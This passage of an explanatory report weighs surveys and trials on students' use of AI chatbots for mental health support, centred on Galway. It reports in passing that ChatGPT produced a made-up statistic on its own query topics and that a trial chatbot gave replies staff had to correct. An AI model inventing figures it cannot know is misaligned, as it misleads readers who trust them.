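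These surveys don't show that chatbots cause distress, because they measured mental health and AI use at the same time and can't establish which came first. The most likely explanation for much of the link is that students who feel bad have more reason to look for support. A third factor, such as loneliness, could also contribute, since a lonely student may be both more depressed and more likely to have only a chatbot to talk to at night.

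Liu's team also compared students who never used AI, those who used it but not for mental health, and those who used it for mental health. The second group had the best mental health, which suggests that using AI in general doesn't make students unwell. The evidence is weak, though, because the groups differed in other ways. For example, the students who never used AI were more likely to be non-binary or LGBQ+.

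*New Horizons in Higher Education*, a survey of 298 health-sciences students in the United Arab Emirates, found that 69.1% had used an AI chatbot. This counted use for any purpose, so it does not support the Galway figure for mental health use. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moderate to extremely severe depression or anxiety. The researchers think this probably reflects students seeking help, and they do not claim that chatbots caused the symptoms.

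Chatbot use could still harm some students. A student might start talking to a chatbot because she is depressed, put off seeing a counsellor as a result, and get worse. In a single survey, she would look the same as a student whom the chatbot had helped a little but who was still depressed. Surveying the same students in October and again in April would at least show whose mental health had changed, and a trial that randomly assigned some of them to use a chatbot could test whether the chatbot caused the change.

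Even if distressed students are more likely to use AI for support, most users may not be in serious distress. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students with Bath's overall rate of 25.1%, 251 would use AI for support. If 100 of the students had very low wellbeing and 35 of those 100 used AI, the other 216 users would come from the remaining 900 students. Students with very low wellbeing would then make up only 14% of users, and a counselling service that assumed every user was in serious distress would be wrong about most of them.

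## How the figure compares with surveys of the wider public

No student survey comes close to Galway's figure, but two surveys of the wider public in Ireland have produced results just above 60%. In one, the Laya healthcare poll from September 2026, 61% had used AI for mental health advice. The figure comes from the AXA Mind Health Report, an annual survey by the polling company Ipsos and the insurance group AXA, which owns Laya. They questioned 19,000 adults aged 18 to 75 in 18 countries between 12 January and 16 February 2026, according to AXA's *Mental health* (2026). The poll can't confirm the Galway result because it took place about seven months before SIN's story and covered adults in general.

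### The AXA and Laya survey

Kitson reported that 45% of the same Irish sample had visited a mental health professional in the previous year. That isn't quite comparable with the 61% for AI, which seems to cover any time up to the survey. The Irish sample was probably about 1,000 people, since the average across the 18 countries was roughly that (19,000 people in total) and AXA Versicherungen's *Mental Health Report* (2026) gives exactly 1,000 for Switzerland.

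The 61% may not be a specifically Irish result, because AXA's press release gives the same figure for all 18 countries together. However, Ipsos' *AXA Mind Health Report 2026* (2026) and AXA UK's *AXA Mind Health Report finds the UK ranks as having the worst* (2026) put the international result at 63%. The Irish and international results also match on another question, with 42% of users in both almost always following the advice. They differ on others. For example, 39% of Irish users had felt uneasy after using AI, compared with 32% internationally. Ireland therefore has its own results, and the shared 61% may be a coincidence, but a journalist who wants to print it should ask Laya for the Irish table first.

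Descriptions of the question vary too. AXA's press release refers to using AI for "mental health matters", while AXA's *2026 Mind Health Report* (2026) refers to finding "advice and information on mental health". *More than 60% people use AI for mental health support* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) refers to "mental health-related questions". All three descriptions are broad enough that a father who asked ChatGPT how to talk to his anxious daughter would presumably count. In Switzerland, where 55% used AI for such matters at least occasionally, 37% used it to learn about their own mental health and 36% to find out how to help someone else.

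Regular use is much rarer. Daily Tribune's *More Filipinos turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) puts it at 21% across all the countries in the AXA survey and 29% in the Philippines. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *AXA Global Healthcare Mind Health Report reveals global differences* (2026), 71% of Filipinos use AI for their mental health at all. Regular users are therefore about a third of all users internationally and two fifths in the Philippines. If Ireland is similar, between 20% and 25% of people there use AI for this regularly, out of the 61% who use it at all.

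The Irish figure may be too high. A third of the Irish users said that advice from AI had led to harmful behaviour. That would be 20% of all adults in Ireland, which is hard to believe unless people counted trivial things such as staying up too late. Some respondents may have ticked yes to everything, as Mercer found in American opt-in polls.

AI use in general also seems too low to support AXA's figure, since the share of people who have used AI for mental health can't exceed the share who have used AI. Microsoft's *Ireland remains a top global market for AI adoption* (2026) estimates that 48.4% of the country's working-age population used AI for any purpose in the first quarter of 2026. Adworld's *New Research from Core Suggests AI Has Gone Mainstream* (2026) reports that 25% of adults in a study of 2,000 used ChatGPT at least weekly. AXA's figure apparently includes people who tried AI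 once, perhaps a year earlier, while Microsoft's covers a single quarter, so both could be right. But it is more likely that AXA's respondents use more technology than the average adult.

AXA and Laya also have a commercial interest in the subject. Laya published the results while announcing that it had expanded its round-the-clock counselling service, and news that people are relying on chatbots helps it promote human counsellors. Ipsos is an established polling company, and there is no sign that the sponsors influenced the answers. The sponsors did choose which results to put in the headline, though, and "21% use AI regularly" would probably have drawn less attention.

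### Young people in Ireland

A better comparison for Galway is Ipsos BVA's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026), commissioned by the French privacy regulator, CNIL, and the insurer Groupe VYV. It surveyed 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 (800 in Ireland and 1,000 each in France, Germany and Sweden) through Ipsos' online panel between 9 and 26 January 2026. Quotas matched the sample to each country's young people on gender, age and region, but the panel is opt-in, so the sample was not random.

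In Ireland, 62% used AI to talk about "intimate and personal" subjects. CNIL's *Les jeunes européens & l'IA conversationnelle* (2026) gives the same figure, alongside 63% for Germany, 54% for Sweden and 48% for France. The category seems to combine four uses from a longer list. The Irish results for each were:

- advice when stressed: 45%
- advice when sad, angry or feeling unwell mentally: 43%
- advice about problems with family, friends or a partner: 43%
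- advice on handling conflicts, including bullying: 38%

Only the items on stress and low mood are clearly about mental health. The share who ticked at least one of them must be between 45%, the figure for the larger item, and 62%, the total for all four items. A figure of almost 60% for Galway would fall within that range but well above either item on its own.

University students may also use AI this way more than the youngest people in the sample. In France, the share was 37% among younger school pupils, 46% in upper secondary school and 55% among students in higher education. If Ireland has a similar pattern, the share among its students is probably somewhat above 62%. This makes Galway's figure seem less unusual than it did beside the student surveys, provided SIN's question was as broad as one about "intimate and personal" subjects.

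English-language readers may have seen different numbers from the same survey. Barbier and Marchandon (2026), in *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows*, reported for Reuters that nearly one in two young people in Europe had discussed such matters with chatbots. That figure is the result for France alone; pooling the four samples gives about 56%. The Irish figure is 14 points higher than the one Reuters reported.

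The Irish Times' *Young people rely on friends and family over online mental health resources* (2026) covers another survey with a University of Galway connection. Its young respondents relied mainly on friends, followed by parents and youth workers. This doesn't contradict the Ipsos BVA results, because someone who relies on friends can still occasionally ask a chatbot about stress, and a question about main sources of support wouldn't pick up that use.

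The Journal's *Warnings issued against using AI as therapy* reported that mental health tops the list of ChatGPT queries in Ireland, but this claim deserves no weight because it came from ChatGPT's own estimate. A chatbot has no access to a count of other people's conversations and will produce a plausible answer anyway. In the ChatGPT logs that McBain and colleagues sorted, less than 5% of conversations were about mental health, even under the loosest definition.

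### Britain, Australia and the United States

The research company Censuswide polled 2,000 people aged 16 and over for the charity Mental Health UK between 27 October and 3 November 2025. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, either regularly or occasionally. The figure was 42% for men and 33% for women. Of those users, 66% reported using general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and 29% reported using purpose-built ones such as Wysa. This supports the guess that most of what surveys call "AI for mental health" is ChatGPT and its competitors.

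A poll of more than 2,300 young people in the Australian state of New South Wales put the share using generative AI for mental health support at 29%, and the share using it for conversation or personal advice at 27%. *Young Australians turning to AI for mental health help* (Wark, 2026) describes the 29% as teenagers in one sentence and as people under 24 in another. It also doesn't make clear whether the 29% is a share of all respondents or only of those who use AI. Nearly three quarters had used AI in the past year, so if the 29% refers only to AI users, it amounts to about 22% of all respondents.

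The denominator is clearer in a study of US adults in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. Both figures exclude people who never use AI, so it would be wrong to say that a third of Americans use AI for mental health.

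### Why the results differ so much

| Survey | Respondents | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos BVA, Ireland | 800 people aged 11 to 25 | AI for intimate and personal subjects | 62% |
| AXA and Laya, Ireland | Adults aged 18 to 75 | AI for mental health advice | 61% |
| Ipsos BVA, France | 1,000 people aged 11 to 25 | AI for intimate and personal subjects | 48% |
| AXA UK | Adults aged 18 to 75 | AI tools for mental health support | 46% |
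| Ipsos BVA, Ireland | 800 people aged 11 to 25 | Advice when sad, angry or mentally unwell | 43% |
| Mental Health UK | 2,000 people aged 16 and over | A chatbot to support mental health or wellbeing | 37% |
| US adults, reported by Gawel | Users of generative AI only | Emotional support, coping advice or other help | Nearly a third |
| New South Wales, reported by Wark | More than 2,300 young people | Generative AI for mental health support | 29% |
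| AXA worldwide, reported by Daily Tribune | 19,000 adults | Regular use for mental health | 21% |
| CRÉDOC, France | People with four or five common complaints | "Relational" AI | 17% |
| CRÉDOC, France | People with none of those complaints | "Relational" AI | 6% |

Differences in wording probably account for more of this spread than anything else. The French research centre CRÉDOC asked about "relational" AI, meaning AI that people turn to for emotional company. Even among people with at least four of five complaints, such as insomnia, nervousness and depression, only 17% used it, far below the 48% of young French people who discussed personal subjects with AI. Age explains part of the gap, but many people who would ask ChatGPT for advice after a row with a friend would not say they have a relationship with it.

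Differences in wording can change the results even within one survey. Ipsos BVA asked the French respondents who use AI how often they talked to it about their personal life or asked it for advice. Of these, 34% said never, so 66% had done so at least once, or 57% of all the young people in the French sample. When the same people answered a question that listed specific uses, the figure was 48%, nine points lower. Some of them may have taken "advice" in the first question to include advice on anything.

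The two British results also differ by nine points (37% for Mental Health UK and 46% for AXA), although the surveys took place within about four months of each other. One likely reason is AXA's wider definition. Another is that AXA interviewed nobody over 75, while Mental Health UK's poll had no stated upper age limit.

In Mental Health UK's poll, 64% of people aged 25 to 34 had used a chatbot for support, compared with 15% of those aged 55 and over. A survey of all adults will therefore usually give a lower figure than the same survey of young adults. Oddly, AXA's 61% for Irish adults up to the age of 75 is almost the same as Ipsos BVA's 62% for people aged 11 to 25. Either AXA's definition was considerably broader or its older respondents were unusually keen on AI.

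The recall period and the type of panel also affect the result, but these surveys don't allow anyone to separate their effects. Most of the published summaries give no recall period, which in practice means "ever" and tends to raise the figure. Online panels also tend to raise it because they leave out people who are rarely online, who are unlikely to confide in a chatbot.

### A check against official figures

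Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) measures how many people use generative AI, but not how many use it for mental health. Its 2025 survey took place in the second quarter of the year (RTÉ, 2025). According to the CSO's *Generative AI*, 66% of students had used generative AI in the three months before the survey, compared with 42% of all internet users. The share of students who used it for mental health support in those months therefore cannot have been higher than 66%.

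If the same share of Galway students used AI in September 2026, the calculation would be:

60 / 66 = 0.91

If the figure is right, about 91% of the students who use AI have turned to it for mental health support. That seems far too high, because many students use ChatGPT only to summarise lecture notes.

A more detailed CSO table fits the Galway figure even less well. In *Percentage of internet users who used any Generative AI tools* (2025), 62% of the students who used generative AI did so for formal education and 60% for private purposes. Since 66% of students used generative AI, about 40% of students used it privately. Talking to a chatbot about a break-up is private use, although a student who asked about exam nerves might have counted that as education. On these figures, 60% of students could hardly have used AI for mental health support in the spring of 2025.

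The CSO does not appear to have published a 2026 figure yet, but Latvia's statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, has. Both countries run the survey to a common European design, which the CSO describes in its notes on the method. *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026) shows that AI use among Latvian internet users rose from 35.1% to 58.2% in a year, and private use rose from 28.0% to 53.0%. Among school pupils and students, 95.8% use AI, and 81.0% use it privately.

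Latvia is not Ireland, but Ipsos BVA's survey also points to high use here, with 89% of 11- to 25-year-olds in Ireland using AI tools in January 2026. The result of the calculation depends heavily on which figure goes into it:

| Share of students who use AI | Where the figure comes from | 60% of all students, as a share of AI users |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | Irish students, spring 2025 | 91% |
| 89% | Irish 11- to 25-year-olds, January 2026 | 67% |
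| 95.8% | Latvian pupils and students, 2026 | 63% |

Growth alone therefore makes the Galway figure possible. Differences between the surveys could also help explain it. The CSO asked about use over three months, while SIN may have asked whether students had ever used AI. The CSO's students include school pupils aged 16 and over, who may use AI less than undergraduates. The CSO also asked about using AI to create content such as text, images and code, and a student who only talks to a chatbot about her feelings might not count that.

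Another result from the same CSO survey makes 60% look high. The Irish Examiner's *Two-thirds of students have used AI services like ChatGPT, CSO finds* (2025) reported that 65% of women aged 16 to 29 had looked up mental health information online, compared with 9% of men that age. If there were equal numbers of men and women, about 37% of the age group would have done so using any website or tool. The gap between the sexes is so wide that one of the figures may be a mistake. But if both are roughly right, 60% for AI alone would be a big change in little more than a year.

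In the Ipsos BVA survey, 62% of young people in Ireland had discussed personal subjects with AI, or 70% of those who used it. That is close to the 67% of AI users needed to produce Galway's result of almost 60%, if 89% of its students use AI. Only 43% of the young people in the Ipsos BVA survey, or 48% of users, had asked AI for advice when sad, angry or mentally unwell. Galway's result is therefore believable if the question covered stress, relationships and everyday worries, but much harder to believe if it asked only about feeling mentally unwell.

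## Why students turn to chatbots

Student Independent News may have asked students why they use AI, but no answers have come to light. The published evidence on reasons comes from elsewhere, and much of it concerns people older than most students. Three surveys have put percentages on the reasons:

- Mental Health UK asked the people in its poll who had used a chatbot for their mental health.
- *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* covers 157 former users of Ash, a purpose-built mental health chatbot, who now get some of their support from general-purpose AI.
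- Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Their average age was 38.

| Reason | Mental Health UK | Former Ash users | Varadarajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy or instant access | 41% | 78% | – |
| Cost | – | 74% | 31% |
| Waiting times | 24% | – | 29% |
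| Privacy | – | 19% | – |
| Discomfort talking to friends or family | 24% | – | – |
| Fear of judgement or misunderstanding | – | – | 53% |
| Not wanting to burden or worry someone | – | – | 62% |

The surveys offered different answers to choose from, so they can't show which reason matters most. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that their list had more reasons about relationships than about access to care. The Ash users may also have cared more about price than most people. One user quoted in *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026) was on a fixed income and doubted they could keep using Ash if it stopped being free.

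### Cost and waiting lists

In *68% of children waiting over a year to access psychology services* (McGivern, 2026), a 20-year-old University of Galway student identified as Emily says she comes from a single-income household and can't afford private counselling. The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, says private counselling starts at €60 a session. At that price, weekly sessions over a twelve-week semester would cost €720.

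Emily is not unusual. *Cost blocks mental health support* (Conlon, 2026) reported that over 40% of young adults named cost as an obstacle to taking care of their mental health. The Irish Times' *Almost half of young adults cite cost issue* (2026) gives the figure as "almost half" and seems to cover the same survey by the charity Mental Health Ireland. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) found that university students' ability to afford therapy strongly predicted whether they intended to seek it.

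The findings above do not show that cost leads people to use chatbots, but *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) provides better evidence. All 21 of its interviewees had used a chatbot for mental health support, and ten described professional help as too expensive or otherwise out of reach.

Heike Schmidt-Felzmann, who researches AI ethics at the University of Galway and practises as a therapist, told The Irish Times that it is understandable for people who can't afford private therapy to turn to ChatGPT. This is a commentator's inference from the price of therapy, though a sensible one. Emily, who can't afford private therapy, waited four months for free counselling from a local service and doesn't mention chatbots in McGivern's article.

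Cost is probably less of a reason for students to turn to chatbots than for other young adults, since the university's counselling is free. It matters more once a student has used up the free sessions.

Even free help can also take months to arrive. Some of Emily's friends spent eight or nine months on waiting lists. In the University Observer's *Campus Counselling Waitlist*, a University College Dublin student says the counselling service took a month to reply to a form. These students don't say that they used a chatbot while they waited, but Jessica, a new mother interviewed by The Irish Times, used ChatGPT when she couldn't see her therapist. She had spent years in therapy, but her therapist was unavailable during the months when she was struggling, so she wrote to ChatGPT about her estranged, dying father.

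### Late at night

Jessica mostly used ChatGPT at night, when she was alone and her thoughts began to spiral. Postgraduates in China similarly described chatbots in *Perceptions of AI-CBT* (2026) as a cheap resource they could use at any time, particularly when they felt low late at night or had a stressful deadline.

Convenience matters even in an emergency. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used AI during a mental health crisis, said turning to ChatGPT "took the least amount of effort".

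Chatbots are available at 3am, but the Samaritans also answer the phone all night, and a Galway student can text a crisis service at any hour. People may choose a chatbot instead because they feel they need a serious problem before they contact a crisis line. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 28% of participants had used AI partly because they didn't think their concern was serious enough for professional help. A student who can't sleep before an exam might well think the same.

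### Privacy, judgement and being a burden

Students may want to keep a problem from people they see every day. One Ash user in *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* disliked the idea of discussing personal matters with someone they would have to meet regularly. Jonathan Cantor, who co-wrote the US study described in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), thinks many young people use chatbots for mental health advice without their parents or clinicians knowing. That would fit a wish for privacy, though some may not mention it because nobody asks.

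Privacy from friends is different from privacy from a technology company. In *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?*, students who worried more about how AI systems protect their data were more likely to prefer a therapist. Emily worried that someone at home would overhear her using an online service. Typing would avoid that problem, but she said she wouldn't try a texting service either.

Fear of judgement is common among Irish students. *Student Gambling, Substance Use & Mental Health* (Murray, Hughes and Monahan, 2026) summarises the national students' union survey of 904 students, in which 30.5% said they would be embarrassed to get help for their mental health and 36.9% said they were afraid of having mental health problems because of how others might treat them. Only 7.8% thought that needing help was a sign of weakness, which suggests that many students fear a judgement few of their peers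 would make.

The published summary doesn't connect that embarrassment to AI, and using a chatbot can be embarrassing too. Some of the Chinese postgraduates expected their peers to judge them for it and thought chatbots were better suited to "others" who were lonely or introverted. Wonkhe reports that students in Cibyl's survey often apologised as they explained their AI use, with phrases such as "it's embarrassing to admit…".

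The same students wrote that they found it hard to talk or didn't want to burden anyone. This second reason gets less attention than cost or waiting lists, but the evidence for it is at least as good. It was the most common reason among the US adults, and 26% of respondents in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* gave it as a reason for using AI in a crisis.

People can worry about being a burden even when they have someone to turn to. Of the US adults, 62.4% cited not wanting to be a burden and 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, so at least 22.3% worried about burdening people without saying that they lacked someone to trust. Kate, a Dublin professional interviewed by The Irish Times, put her feelings about a workplace bully into ChatGPT instead of "bombarding" her husband with them.

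More counselling appointments would do little for a student who worries about being a burden or being judged. Most of the US participants (71.3%) were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. For 49.0%, the most important reason for turning to a chatbot was personal, such as burden or judgement, compared with 18.8% for barriers such as price and waiting times. The gap is wide, although the longer list of personal reasons probably inflated it.

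### The help available in Galway

The University of Galway offers free counselling to all registered students, including part-time ones. To book, a student emails the service, fills in registration forms and joins a waiting list. According to the service's *About Us* page, the first session is an assessment and each session lasts 50 minutes.

University of Galway's counselling service aims to offer a first appointment within 10 working days, according to its *FAQs*, but warns that the wait can be longer at busy times. Its web pages don't include a measured waiting time for this year. The University Times once reported an average of 4.1 days, but that figure is out of date because it comes from when the university was still NUI Galway, probably from the 2020–21 academic year. Students in crisis can ask for a same-day appointment.

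Counselling is short-term. The FAQs list up to four sessions, while University of Galway's *One-to-One Counselling* page lists up to four per semester, which would allow eight in an academic year. Students who need more can get help finding an outside service, where they may face the prices and waiting lists that Emily described. The university does not offer online counselling to students who are actively suicidal or have severe or ongoing difficulties, and directs them to in-person help from a GP or local mental health services.

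The office opens from 9am to 1pm and from 2pm to 5pm on weekdays, with some evening appointments on Tuesdays and Wednesdays during term. At other times, University of Galway's *Student Counselling Service* page lists these options:

- texting "Galway" to 50808, a free-standing crisis text service from spunout.ie that runs day and night
- the Samaritans on 116 123
- Pieta House, a suicide prevention charity, on 1800 247 247
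- the student's own GP, or the emergency department at the hospital in Galway
- Togetherall, a moderated online community where students can post anonymously at any hour

The university also has a Student Health Unit, and students can approach the Students' Union welfare officer about personal problems. The HSE told McGivern that some of its mental health services are free and immediately available online, while others need a referral from a GP or another health professional. Emily found the online services impersonal and the wait for the others too long.

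The best-known HSE waiting list covers children and young people, so it doesn't show how long most university students, who are adults, would wait. At the end of January 2026, 29,201 children and young people in Ireland were waiting for primary care psychology, and 16,804 of them (58%) had waited at least a year. Mairéad Farrell, a Galway West member of parliament who publicised the figures, said they included many students.

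### The pressures on students

Many students in Ireland have reason to look for support. In the students' union survey, 42.8% had experienced difficulties with their mental health often or all the time over the previous year. Smaller groups said that these difficulties often or always had particular effects:

- 34.9% said they affected their studies
- 31.3% said they affected their experience of college
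- 14.3% said they made them consider dropping out

More than a quarter of respondents (26.6%) felt lonely often or always, but the average wellbeing score was fairly high, and 74.1% knew where they or a friend could get help. Because students chose whether to take part, the survey may overstate how common difficulties were.

If 42.8% of Galway's roughly 20,000 students have frequent difficulties, that is about 8,600 people. The counselling service sees around 10% of students a year, or about 2,000. Even if all of them were among those 8,600, about 6,600 students with frequent difficulties would not have seen a campus counsellor that year. Some will have gone elsewhere. In the national sample, 17.3% had sought help off campus since starting college.

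Students in Galway are also under financial strain. Student Independent News reported in September 2026 that a year at college there costs an estimated €16,064, based on the Switcher.ie research. On the first night of that month, students slept in tents in Eyre Square, in the city centre, to protest against the housing shortage. As Emily pointed out, high living costs leave less money for private counselling, and a student who can't find a room is likely to be anxious about it. Either problem might lead students to use chatbots, but this is speculation.

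Youth services are also busier. Jigsaw, an Irish youth mental health charity, received more than 11,000 referrals in 2025, 23% more than the year before, according to The Irish Times' *Demand for youth mental health services accelerating at ‘unprecedented pace’* (2026).

### People still come first

Most young people who want support still go to someone they know, and friends came first in the survey that The Irish Times reported on 6 July 2026. Over a third of those surveyed had experience of mental health conditions, so the result includes people who have needed more than a little help.

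On the same day, the University of Galway and Ulster University launched a policy brief on digital mental health support. According to the University of Galway's *Cross-border research calls for trusted, youth-centred digital mental health supports* (2026), young people use digital tools mainly for "light-touch emotional regulation". They want distraction, a positive message or a short check-in, and have little interest in long programmes. The brief draws on a discussion among policymakers, practitioners, researchers and young people, so it doesn't measure how common each use is, and it covers digital tools in general, not only chatbots. But it supports the idea that many of the students in the 60% wanted brief, simple support.

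Cibyl found that the share of respondents who turn to friends, partners and colleagues has fallen from 57% in 2021 to 47%. The share turning to family fell from 44% to 40%, and to school or university medical teams from 22% to 19%, while the share turning to academic staff rose from 10% to 16%. The change in Cibyl's sample could explain some of these falls, since graduates, for example, have less reason to visit a university medical team. The figures are therefore not clear evidence that chatbots have taken the place of friends.

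Wonkhe argues that students turn to chatbots "when people aren't there". Its main evidence is that 60% of respondents prefer in-person counselling and 19% prefer online counselling. But online counsellors are also people, so these figures don't show whether students would choose a human over a chatbot.

Fordham University in the US describes a survey in which 92 of its undergraduates rated AI as worse at offering support than family, friends and mental health professionals. Students with less supportive families rated AI higher than other students did. The sample was small and came from one university, so the exact scores wouldn't mean much for Galway. The survey also measured how good students think the support is, which doesn't always decide where they go for it. A student might think her sister gives better advice than ChatGPT but still use ChatGPT at 3am because she doesn't want to wake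 her.

### Whether chatbots replace human help

Some students may talk to a chatbot instead of a person, some may do both, and some might otherwise have told nobody. The evidence that many people do both is fairly strong. Many of Cibyl's respondents said they use AI alongside other support, and Sandle reports the same pattern among adolescents in England. Orlagh Reid, an Irish psychotherapist, told The Irish Times that a client mentions ChatGPT in a session at least every second day. Her clients are all in therapy, so her experience can't show how many other people have only a chatbot to talk to.

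Some people rely on AI alone. Among the former Ash users who described how AI fits into their lives, 43.4% called it one of several sources of support and 31.6% called it their main one. In the US survey, 16.3% of participants, or about 33 people, had no other support, and 70% of this group reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. Most participants, including most of those receiving professional treatment, said AI had replaced some of their care.

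It is harder to know how many users would otherwise have sought no help. Mental Health UK suggests that AI may be reaching men who would have gone without help, because men are traditionally less likely to seek it but were more likely than women to use a chatbot. However, the men who use chatbots could be the ones who would have seen a therapist anyway.

In the AXA figures that Kitson reported for Ireland, 61% used AI and 45% saw a professional. This means that roughly 16% to 55% used AI but did not see a professional that year, depending on how much the two groups overlapped. The doubts about that sample also apply to this range, and it does not show what these people would have done without AI. Some would have talked to a friend, and others had no need of a professional.

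Chatbots are unlikely to be replacing human services on a large scale. Demand for those services might then fall, but Jigsaw's referrals went up, and chatbots are sending more young people to spunout.ie's messaging service. Growing need could still be offsetting a smaller shift to chatbots. These trends also don't cover conversations with friends, which nobody counts. Of the AI users surveyed by Cibyl, 19% use it to vent their worries and frustrations, some of which they might once have shared with a friend.

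Varadarajan and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether AI replaced other support or provided support where there was none. Tiffany Yip, a Fordham psychologist who co-authored the study of 92 students, also regards the question as open. A survey could help answer it by asking students to recall the last time they talked to a chatbot about their feelings and say what they would have done if it had been unavailable. Their answers would be guesses, but they would at least distinguish students who would have rung a friend from those who would have told nobody.

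## Whether chatbots help or harm people in distress

Students in poor mental health are the most likely to ask a chatbot for support, so it matters whether the conversation helps them. The best evidence of benefit comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose who gets the chatbot. This makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot. Most trials have tested chatbots built for mental health, but at least one included ChatGPT.

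### Trials of purpose-built chatbots

Researchers at Dartmouth College in the US built a therapy chatbot, Therabot, using expert dialogues between therapists and patients. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) tested it with 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some got Therabot straight away. They received daily prompts to use it for four weeks, then had access without prompts for another four. The rest went on a waiting list. In all three conditions, symptoms fell further among Therabot users than among those on the waiting list, at both four and eight weeks.

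Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average falls among Therabot users of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. If people on the waiting list also improved, the chatbot's own effect was smaller than these figures. About 95% of the people with access used Therabot, for six hours on average, but that percentage doesn't measure how many dropped out.

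Staff monitored the roughly 100 users throughout. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. The Dartmouth researchers warn that generative AI can be dangerous in a mental health crisis if no clinician oversees it.

In a larger trial in Israel in 2025, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 university students who reported distress to 12 weeks with an AI platform called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*). Anxiety fell by 2.15 points more with Kai than on the waiting list, on a scale from 0 to 21, and depression fell by 1.99 points more, on a scale from 0 to 27. A student's anxiety score would fall by two points if, for example, her worrying and restlessness each eased from "more than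 half the days" to "several days". Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

Kai also reduced anxiety more than group therapy did, by 2.17 points. But its advantage over the waiting list was almost the same, so the group therapy can't have reduced anxiety much more than waiting did. Outperforming it is therefore weak evidence that Kai would match a good therapist. For depression, the researchers report an advantage only over the waiting list.

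The trial's abstract doesn't give a drop-out rate, but the researchers analysed students in their original groups, whether or not they kept using Kai. This prevents a treatment from looking more effective because the people it didn't help dropped out. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), which appears to describe the same trial with 977 students, reports that the improvements in anxiety and well-being were still present three months later.

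According to a news release on EurekAlert!, Kai also has a human support team that is available at all hours and receives an alert when the system detects acute distress. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* quotes the investigators as saying that such a tool probably works best alongside other care or as an early step.

Two other trials had less encouraging results. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* tested Wysa on patients in London who were waiting for talking therapy, much like students on a counselling list. Only 76 of the 625 people invited entered the trial, and the researchers lost touch with 30 of those who did. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but the results show no sign of one.

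The other trial, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), gave students at several universities an AI well-being app, which they used about three and a half days a week. The app helped maintain positive feelings such as calm but had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or anger. An app like that might suit a student who is doing fairly well, but it would be a poor choice for one who is depressed.

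Pooling trials like these into one average has limited use. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* that earlier reviews often combined different age groups, types of chatbot and comparison groups. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* that most reviews looked at older chatbots, which follow fixed rules or pick from stored replies.

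### The trouble with waiting lists

People often join a trial when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better a month later anyway. Comparing them with people on a waiting list accounts for this, because both groups have the same chance to recover on their own.

Comparing people who have a chatbot with people waiting for one can still make the chatbot look more effective than it is. People who expect to get it in eight weeks may put off seeing a GP, and so do worse than if they had never heard of the trial. Those who already have it get reminders, attention and hope, any of which might lift their mood. Participants also know which group they are in when they rate their own symptoms, which could bias their ratings.

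Suppose a student's depression questionnaire score would fall from 15 to 13 over two months if she carried on as normal. On a trial's waiting list, she postpones her GP appointment and her score falls only to 14. With the chatbot, it falls to 11. The chatbot's measured benefit in the trial is three points, although using it is only two points better than carrying on as normal. If any friendly app with daily reminders would have lowered her score to 12, the therapy in the chatbot accounts for one point.

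Researchers can avoid much of this by giving the comparison group something else to do. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games, each used for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or relationships. Heinz and colleagues recommend that future research on Therabot include an active comparison and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

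### ChatGPT in a trial

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of chatbot most students use. They asked 60 adults to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for three weeks. Another 44 used ChatMind, an AI therapy app, and 43 used neither.

Depression scores fell more in both chatbot groups than in the comparison group. The standardised effect, which is the difference between groups divided by the typical spread of people's scores, was 0.44 for ChatGPT and 0.47 for ChatMind. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.44 means the average ChatGPT user did better than about 67% of the comparison group.

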